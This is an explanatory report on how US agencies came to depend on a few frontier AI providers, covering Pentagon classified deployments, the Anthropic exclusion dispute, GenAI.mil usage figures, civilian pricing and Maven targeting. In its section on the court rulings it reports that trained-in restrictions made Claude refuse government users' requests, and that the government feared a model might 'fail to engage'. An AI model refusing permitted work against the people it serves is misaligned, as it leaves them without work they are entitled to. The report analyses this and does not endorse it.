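# Government and corporate reliance on a few frontier AI providers, from office analysis to military targeting

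## How does a frontier model reach an agency or a company, and who controls it there?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all are large language models, which learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and can then answer a written request, or prompt, with prose, computer code or commands to other software. Few companies can afford to train one. The main American ones are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026. Federal agencies and large firms mostly buy access to these companies' models instead of building their own. Several other organisations usually stand between the company that trained a model and the person using it, and each has some power to change or end the service.

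Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Running the model requires this file and enough of the right computers, and anyone who has both can do it. Use does not change the weights, so an unaltered copy will work the same next year as it does today, though better models will have appeared by then. Control therefore depends in large part on who holds a copy of the weights and whose computers run it.

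Most customers don't hold a copy of the model. They send prompts through an API (application programming interface), a standard way for one program to send requests to another over a network and receive replies. If an insurer adds Anthropic's model, Claude, to its claims software, for example, each prompt might go from the insurer's systems to machines operated by Anthropic or a cloud company, which send back a text reply. This arrangement requires little work from the customer and leaves the provider with a lot of control. The provider can scan prompts, decline some, replace the model with a newer one or close the account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes interrupt it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District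 of California in one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought against the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense).

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and the customer downloads them and runs the model on its own computers. After that, the developer cannot read the prompts or take the copy back. The customer pays for the machines and staff, and has to find and install any better version itself.

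The same model can serve as a chatbot, which only answers, or as an agent, which uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, such as searching a database, running some code and filing the result. Because an agent works with little direction, a fault or a sudden refusal can spoil the whole task rather than one answer. Claude was still closer to a chatbot on the Pentagon's classified networks when its removal began in March 2026. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it had no connection to "effectors", meaning anything that could launch a weapon or otherwise act in the physical world.

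### One query on a secret network

Suppose an analyst at a US military command wants a summary of forty overnight reports about a foreign port. The reports are secret, so she works on a network with no ordinary internet connection. She types her request into a system such as Maven, Palantir's software for planning operations and combining intelligence.

An analyst's own agency can cut off her access to a model sooner than anyone else can. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the General Services Administration announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership called for firewall blocks. None of these steps required Anthropic to act. The analyst can rephrase her question,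 ignore the answer or write the summary herself, but she cannot change the model.

Her prompt goes first to the software of the integrator, the company that builds a provider's model into a larger system. That software typically finds the reports she has clearance to read, adds them and some standing instructions to the prompt, sends it all to the model and displays the reply. Within its contract, the integrator therefore decides which model answers, what data it receives and where in the system it appears. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". Adapting the rest of the system takes longer, because the integrator and its users have to detach and rebuild, piece by piece, everything they fitted to the old model.

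The model's weights sit on servers, often those of a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. An operator that shuts down those servers shuts down the model, even if the provider and the integrator want it to keep running. The rules are stricter for secret work than for ordinary business. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the Pentagon's security requirements for cloud services. The January 2025 edition of its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*, since revised, requires a service that holds secret data to run on dedicated infrastructure, separate from the company's other machines. DISA still expects that service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one. A software service that runs on another company's cloud may lose its own approval if the cloud loses its approval.

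That approval is a layer of its own, although no data passes through it. DISA sorts work into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the information and the harm that a breach or failure could do:

- Level 2 covers public information and other unclassified material that needs little protection.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy requires agencies to safeguard.
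- Level 5 covers unclassified national security systems and controlled information that needs stronger protection. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models for unclassified work, started here, and officials planned to extend it to higher levels, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).
- Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Users reach it through private connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, or through other approved circuits.

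AI announcements often mention Impact Level 7 alongside Level 6, but DISA's guide does not define Level 7 and leaves all work classified above secret to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

A commercial cloud service needs two approvals before the analyst can use it. DISA first judges whether the service is secure enough to hold Pentagon information at a given level and, if so, grants a provisional authorization. An official in the organisation that wants the service then decides whether to accept the risk of that particular use and grant an authority to operate. DISA can later revoke a provisional authorization, though it regards this as an extreme measure and tries to fix the problem with the company first.

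A provisional authorization can be reused, which shortens each later approval, as AWS points out to its defense customers. This favours companies that already have one. A newcomer needs a sponsor inside the Pentagon and an outside assessment, and for secret work it also needs clearances for its facilities and staff. Anthropic obtained its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Kahn remarked that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

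Anthropic gives a copy of its model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The copy then runs without Anthropic's involvement, so an analyst's prompts never reach the company.

### What the provider can still do

How much control a provider keeps over its models became a central question in Anthropic's lawsuits. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard one of them, asked both sides whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. Anthropic answered that it could not see or technically control a deployed model and had no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

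The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard the other case, accepted that account in August. Anthropic cannot read prompts, alter the model or shut it down on the Pentagon's systems. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. These facts rest on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness. Still, the government produced no evidence against them, and it changed its argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, declared on March 17 that its leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model.

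The provider regains influence when it supplies a new version. Anthropic trains a new model rather than patching the deployed Claude, and the customer installs it in place of the old one. Before the switch, the cloud company and the Pentagon test the new model with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The Pentagon can therefore reject a version that performs badly. But the tests cover only a sample of the model's behaviour, and nobody can yet determine from the weights everything it will refuse.

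The government's lawyer warned the appeals court in May of "red line" restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess operations.

In September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*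 (2026). The court found training and possible updates enough to uphold the exclusion. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a critical defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

A month earlier the California court, ruling under a different statute, had described Anthropic's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with the model) as a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means to enforce. The appeals court's majority wrote that Anthropic could enforce such limits through training. I think both descriptions can be right because they describe different points in time.

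 A contract gives Anthropic no hold on a copy that is already running, while training shapes a model before anyone delivers it.

There is little evidence, however, that Anthropic has used training against the military's wishes. The refusals described in the California order happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve them. The worry also applies to other companies. The government conceded that Claude's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the California court noted that many defense software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

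A provider can also stop supplying new versions. If it withdraws entirely, an API customer can lose the service at once. On a classified network, the installed copy would technically keep working until someone removed it, but its users would lose the next model and the provider's help with faults. That loss matters more the faster rival models improve.

### Dependence and concentration

A user depends more on a supplier the more work would stop without it and the longer a replacement would take. An office is heavily dependent if it would lose most of its output for six months, but not if it would lose an hour of work a week and could replace the supplier within days. Market concentration is a measure of how few suppliers there are to choose from.

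Concentration and dependence can occur separately. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so concentration there was about as high as it could be. Yet an office that used Claude occasionally to tidy memos hardly depended on it, since its staff could do that themselves. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on those networks. This did not immediately reduce the dependence of a team that had built its daily routines around Claude. Its work would still have stopped without Claude, and any replacement would still have needed approval, a connection to the team's data and testing.

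Having several suppliers also does little to reduce reliance on each one unless they do the same job. Michael, explaining the May agreements, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and said the new suppliers included open-source developers, makers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS, Breaking Defense reported. Extra cloud capacity does not replace a model that fails, and models hosted on one company's servers all go down if those servers fail. Reflection, the open-source developer among the eight, had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July to ask why the Pentagon had chosen it.

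## How did federal agencies come to rely on so few providers?

Federal agencies adopted frontier models in two ways. The Pentagon got Claude for classified work through a contractor whose software it already used, and no rival model followed for more than a year. Providers offered their chatbots to the whole government for office work at a dollar or less, and millions of employees soon had access.

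### Claude reaches the classified networks

Anthropic's federal business began with national security. When the company announced a Pentagon award in July 2025, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said its first federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier. Anthropic took a larger step in November 2024 by partnering with Palantir and AWS, as American Bazaar reported.

*A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, attributes the Pentagon's wide use of Claude to the model's integration with Palantir. The integration mattered because Palantir already had approval for classified operations, which probably spared Anthropic part of the approval process that newcomers face. Anthropic would have had this advantage even if Claude had been no better than its rivals. Anthropic also built the Claude Gov models for strategic planning,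 operational support and intelligence analysis.

Claude was still the only model on the classified networks in March 2026, according to Fortune. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as later conceding that, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, it was a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He was concerned about quality, since troops would have been stuck with that model even if it had lagged behind others. Michael has an interest in presenting Claude's removal as sensible, but Fortune's account supports his claim that the Pentagon relied on a single model.

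The word "solely" is accurate only for the secret networks, though. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) listed several other ways for staff to reach commercial models. Headquarters and commands could use an Army workspace that ran on software from the company Ask Sage, and the Pentagon had embedded models in data platforms such as Advana and Maven.

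### Four contracts with a $200 million ceiling

In the same announcement, on July 14, 2025, the CDAO named four frontier providers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each received an award worth up to $200 million to develop agents for military, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon therefore had three potential alternatives to Claude seven months before it ordered Claude's removal, but the awards paid for prototypes and did not include permission to run them on secret networks. The other three companies reached agreements for classified use only in 2026.

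The contracts were not public until The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications range from logistics and intelligence to combat and automated decisions.

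All four companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test datasets drawn from its work, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would provide their best language models, brief officials on how those models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The companies also promised to forecast the risks of future models, and Google agreed to give briefings on how adversaries use AI.

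The work expanded over time. Later versions of the contracts list more deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions. A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations.

These terms suggest a kind of reliance that user counts don't measure. If a provider's engineers help install the system and its experts advise on what to adopt next, the Pentagon depends on the company for judgment as well as software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products, and that independent assessors should do it instead. The contracts' rationale is that developers can see the next models coming, so their forecasts could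 spare the Pentagon a surprise. The Pentagon also hears from competing companies, which have some reason to point out one another's weaknesses, but this is a weaker safeguard on questions where they all want the same thing, such as whether the military should adopt more AI.

The Pentagon could pay up to $200 million under each contract. At the time of the award, it legally committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic, according to the contract database HigherGov, which lists the same sum for OpenAI. That is about 1% of the maximum in each case. Later payments may have raised the totals considerably, but the "$200 million contract" that Fortune reported the government had cancelled was described by the most Anthropic could have earned from it.

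Federal AI contracts as a whole show the same gap between potential value and money obligated. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The contracts could be worth $91.8 billion, nearly all of it at the Pentagon, but agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion, or about 8%. In the researchers' first sample, which ended in January 2022, the share obligated was 74%. Newer contracts have had less time to pay out, which may explain part of the fall. The sample covers far more than frontier models.

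Denford and colleagues found that 87% of the firms held only one or two contracts, and they took this as a sign of a healthy market. But a count of contracts doesn't show which models the contractors use. Dozens of small firms can sell products that all send their prompts to the same two or three models.

### GenAI.mil and its user numbers

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the only frontier model. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. In February, the Pentagon announced a partnership to add ChatGPT (War Department, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), but ChatGPT and Grok did not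 arrive until August 31, 2026. So for almost nine months the portal relied on Google much as the secret networks had relied on Anthropic.

Adoption looked very fast. Within two months the portal had passed one million users, and five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). The Pentagon reported 1.3 million users on May 1 (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). CDAO put the number at over 1.6 million in June, and it had reached 1.7 million by early July (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

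Most of these figures appear to count everyone who has ever used the portal, so they can only go up. Someone who logged on once in January would still be in the July total. Warren complained in her July letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had offered only the amount of use as evidence of success.

The prompt counts allow a rough test of how deep the use went. The May 1 announcement gave "tens of millions" of prompts over five months. If that means anything from 20 million to 99 million, the average user sent between 15 and 76. A Pentagon post on LinkedIn, which CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported later that month, narrows the range:

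57 million prompts ÷ 1.3 million users ≈ 44 prompts per user

Over five months, that is about two prompts a week. This average is too low for users who joined late, but the first million had all been on the portal for about three months. If drafting a memo and asking for a few changes takes six prompts, the average user had used the portal for seven or eight such tasks since it opened.

A small group of regular users could account for most of the prompts, even though the average is low. Suppose a tenth of the users sent 80% of the prompts. Those 130,000 people would have sent about 350 each, enough for regular use, while everyone else sent about ten. The published totals are consistent with this split and with many others. Prompt counts also understate the work that agents do, since one instruction can start a long task. According to the same LinkedIn post, there were more than 870,000 agent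 sessions, which is still less than one per user.

The Pentagon's figures for agents are hard to compare. In May it announced that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", but two months later Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said there were more than 100,000 custom agents. The larger figure may cover every agent that anyone ever started, and the smaller one only those that users built for themselves.

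Michael went further in June, saying that the Pentagon had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million people, out of 3.5 million, "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). At one prompt a day each, 1.5 million people would send 57 million prompts in 38 days, but the portal's users had taken about five months to send that many. That same month, CDAO put the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil at 1.6 million. Michael was most likely describing total users as daily users.

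Better evidence came in September, when the Pentagon's top AI officer said that GenAI.mil had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count leaves out people who tried the portal once and gave up. If the number is right, more than half of Michael's 3.5 million people used the portal that week, and the spring averages are out of date.

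The user count still doesn't show what people were doing in the portal. In June the Pentagon had moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching policy documents, into the portal, so somebody looking up a regulation may now count as a user. Some use is also compulsory. One official told Vincent that an "edict" barred staff from bringing in work they had not run through AI at least once.

Early users praised the portal mainly for help with office chores such as memos, slides and award nominations, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Another official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home, on a private subscription, produced as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official also said that GenAI.mil had no API, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let them build agents. The complaint about agents seems to conflict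 with the Pentagon's own numbers, but the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs.

This suggests that reliance on GenAI.mil was broad but fairly shallow, at least until the summer. Most offices could have written their own memos if Gemini had disappeared. Reliance could deepen as people store files and build assistants in one company's product, because switching to another would mean redoing at least some of that work. A defense official quoted by BGR had already called the portal "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

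### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, the Pentagon announced seven new suppliers for its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. Officials added an eighth, Oracle, hours later, Breaking Defense reported. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", where leaving a supplier costs too much.

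Half of the eight companies on the list mainly supply cloud services or chips, and only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX provide leading frontier models. The Pentagon had already had contracts with the AI businesses of all three since July 2025, and the number of such providers under contract had fallen from four to three. The main change was that these three could now put their models on networks where only Claude had run.

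Allies buy from some of the same companies. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired a version of Maven from Palantir for its operational headquarters, so the alliance and the Pentagon now share an integrator. A fault in Palantir's own software could affect both. They may use different AI models, however, because Palantir can connect different models for different customers. Removing Claude from the American system would not by itself remove it from an ally's.

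### A dollar or less for civilian agencies

Low prices were a major reason agencies outside the Pentagon came to rely on a few providers. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases on behalf of the whole government, and its OneGov program seeks discounts that any agency can use. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. Six days later, it offered Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. It added Gemini at $0.47 per agency later that month and Grok at $0.42 in September.

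These were trial prices. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, explained that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. The prices suggest that providers accepted almost nothing so that staff would get used to their products over the year and agencies would pay more afterwards. Later events at one department fit this inference well.

According to GSA, its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees by the time it announced OpenAI's renewal in 2026. Neither number measures reliance, because an employee can have access and never log on, and the savings depend on what agencies would have bought at full price.

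The near-free period is now ending. GSA's *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI) lists the terms as of November 25, 2026. OpenAI gives agencies 50% off until December 2028, and Anthropic gives 40% off until January 2029. Both now charge by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes, so agencies that use the models more pay more. Gemini and Grok still cost under fifty cents per agency until February and March 2027. GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly and advises them to set limits.

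### What civilian agencies use the models for

The fullest record of federal AI use is the inventory that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects each year. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Common tasks include finding and summarising text, analysing data, making predictions and running chatbots. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", which brings extra rules on managing risk. Nearly half of those were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where they include summaries of clinical data and a voice bot for call centers.

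Estimates of the growth differ because they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec compared the new total with 1,757 uses in 2024 and got a rise of 105%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Part of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop this was mainly because the agency had changed what it reported, which now included research projects.

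Only 1,818 of the entries, about half, were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many don't involve language models. Use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose more steeply, though from a small base. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found 32 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

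Brookings (2026) found that federal AI use is concentrated in a handful of large agencies. In the inventory, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice account for just over half of all entries.

The inventory is a poor guide to which providers agencies depend on. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 uses, by GovExec's count, and Claude in 25, mostly at HHS and the State Department. But a single entry might be a chatbot for 50,000 people or an experiment in one laboratory. Product names also don't always show who supplies the underlying model. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so an agency that lists both Copilot and ChatGPT may be relying mainly on OpenAI for both.

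Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that over three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. The Act covers 24 agencies, so at least 19 of them had done this, giving access to at least 190,000 people. The true number could be several times higher, but it would still include people who have access and don't use it.

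Anthropic's more recent *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude, and that use at federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic did not give the starting number, and its $1 offer had been open for only about two months when that year began. Its examples are mostly about programming and security. In one, a federal team using Claude took about two days to find and fix a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. A human tester had missed the flaw the month before.

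Agencies seem to be learning little from one another about how to buy these products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) mainly recommends that they start collecting and applying lessons from past purchases.

### HHS decides to keep Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how a trial can turn into reliance. It gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer, and disabled it a few months later when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini. A federal judge later blocked the ban, and Claude returned to HHS.

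In October 2026, with the $1 deal about to expire, HHS gave notice that it planned to buy Claude without a competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, read the notice as an admission that the department depended on Claude. She also pointed out that the listed functions are fairly ordinary for a chatbot.

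HHS replied that the award was a six-month bridge to keep vital services running while it arranged a longer contract. Tillipman was not satisfied, because the department had known the expiry date all along. FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* reported that David Timm, a lawyer who handles disputes over government contracts, saw another weakness in the justification. HHS had already lost Claude once, during the ban, and had been "able to muddle through", presumably on other models. The department could evidently work without Claude, but after less than a year of nearly free use, it preferred to skip a competition rather than go without Claude again.

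## What do the models do in intelligence analysis and military targeting?

Much of what language models do for military and intelligence staff resembles the work HHS wanted Claude for, such as finding and summarising documents and drafting text. On the classified networks, Claude turned large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence, according to Scientific American. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

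Suppose the analyst who wanted a summary of forty reports now has to search ten thousand. That is too much text for one prompt, so search software first finds the passages closest in meaning to her question and gives only those to the model. The model can then write a one-page brief that cites the reports behind each point. If the search misses an important report, the brief will leave it out, however well the model writes, and she won't be able to tell from the brief that it is missing.

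She can also ask for a short program, such as one that uses a table of port records to count the ships arriving each day. Code like this is often easier to check than a summary, because she can run it on a day she has already counted by hand. An agent can combine these steps, so that every morning it might search the new reports, run the program and draft the brief for her to review.

Little public evidence shows how well the models do this with secret material. Anthropic told the California court that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, but a company's account of its own customers is weak evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, also credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities" at the February 2026 meeting where he threatened to exclude the company.

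### Reported time savings

Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent had cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. Hetrick's team built the agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, working alongside the soldiers. The team also made an agent that writes spot reports, short first accounts of an event, for the White House's World Cup task force. It cut the time per report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

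The spot-report agent cut time by a larger percentage than the cyber workflow, 92.5% against 85%, but it saves only 18.5 minutes per report. Staff would have to write about 275 spot reports to save as many hours as one run of the cyber workflow. The minutes may still matter more during an emergency, when others can't act until they have the report.

Both figures come from the team that built the agents, and it is unclear whether they include the time people spend checking the output. If a cyber officer needed 20 hours to check the agent's 15 hours of work, the job would take 35 hours and the saving would fall from 85 hours to 65, which would still be a large gain.

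The military also uses AI for administrative work. The Army built a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. The chatbot draws on a curated collection of approved procedures, and senior recruiters get fewer of these questions as a result. The Pentagon is also testing AI for drafting routine contract language, Edwards reported. About 90% of the terms in such agreements are standard, so the model has little new text to write.

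Officials openly acknowledge some of the limits. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a conference in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at joining up its supply and logistics records (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This limits which records a model can summarise. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told the same conference that the Pentagon was short of secure computing power because it cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers.

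Combining records creates a security problem too. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom, gave the hypothetical example of a model with access to maintenance schedules, equipment records and deployment plans. Someone could ask it which units are likely to have trouble in the next 60 days, and the answer might be more sensitive than any of the documents it came from. The same ability to combine sources makes the models useful to intelligence analysts.

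### From drone footage to Maven

Maven began in April 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the original technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). So the project had already survived losing a major AI supplier eight years before the Pentagon removed Claude. Palantir took over and built a command system around the image recognition. US forces used it during the Kabul airlift in 2021 and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022.

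In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. That is 6.5 times the ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon award. Neither ceiling shows how much the Pentagon actually spent.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to military leaders on March 9, 2026 that Maven would become a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget, which makes it harder to drop than an experiment. Feinberg moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir. These details come from a Reuters report retold in The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir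 AI as core US military system*. CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were urging it to tell the public more, as CDAO used to.

Claude was added to Maven in late 2024. Staff used it to propose targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence from the field, according to a Washington Post report carried in Turkish in Anadolu Agency's *ABD, İran'a yönelik saldırılarında Anthropic'in yapay zeka uygulaması Claude'ı yoğun olarak kullanıyor*.

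Maven had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025. Mazol put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, so it at least doubled every eight months. Earlier figures are less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that the 20,000 active users were four times the March 2024 total, which implies about 5,000 then. But Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. He may have been counting everyone with an account, not just active users.

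*Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) reports that, according to two of the Post's anonymous sources, most parts of the military used Claude and Maven together every day. "Most parts" must mean most organisations rather than most people, since Maven's 50,000 users are under 2% of the more than 3 million people with access to GenAI.mil, and some of them may not use its language model.

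Stanley said Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It is now spreading into logistics, readiness and budgeting. Staff save time by working in one place, but as the Pentagon retires other systems, it has fewer to fall back on. Over time this may make Palantir harder to replace than any of the companies whose models run inside Maven.

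### How a target becomes a strike

US military doctrine treats targeting as a cycle. A commander sets objectives, and intelligence staff find and vet targets that would serve those objectives. Planners match each target to a weapon, a commander approves the strike, forces carry it out, and analysts assess the result. Military lawyers advise along the way. Staff may prepare a fixed target, such as a command bunker, weeks or years in advance. If a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel during a battle, they have to work through much the same steps in minutes or hours.

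Imagine that the objective is to stop attacks on shipping, and that one possible target is a warehouse that may hold anti-ship missiles.

People set the objective, under orders from political leaders. Image recognition contributes little at this stage, but a language model can summarise the intelligence or simulate how an enemy might respond. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios" in the Iran war. It is not known whether a simulation ever changed a plan.

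Analysts then look for targets. Palantir's public demonstrations show Maven taking in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image recognition trained on millions of labelled pictures puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. This technology grew out of the 2017 project and doesn't need a language model. It might recognise missile trucks parked outside the warehouse, but it can't identify anything inside.

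A language model can help find evidence that the pictures don't show. It could read thousands of intercepts and shipping records and point out three that mention missile parts at that address. An analyst vetting the target then has to check whether the evidence is reliable and current. All three reports may repeat the same informant, in which case they count as only one source, and the missiles may have left months ago. Staff also have to confirm that the building isn't on a no-strike list and that destroying it would serve the objective. It is not publicly known whether Claude took any part in vetting.

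The Post's sources described a larger role for Claude in finding targets. As planning for Iran went on, two of them said, Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. This account doesn't make clear which parts of the work Claude did and which the rest of Maven did. The coordinates could have come from image recognition or an existing database, with Claude only retrieving them and writing up the list. The ranking could reflect Claude's reading of the reports, Palantir's software or priorities that people had entered. Another model could probably take over easily if Claude only wrote up the list, but if Claude determined the order, a new model might put different targets at the top, and staff would need to test it much more carefully.

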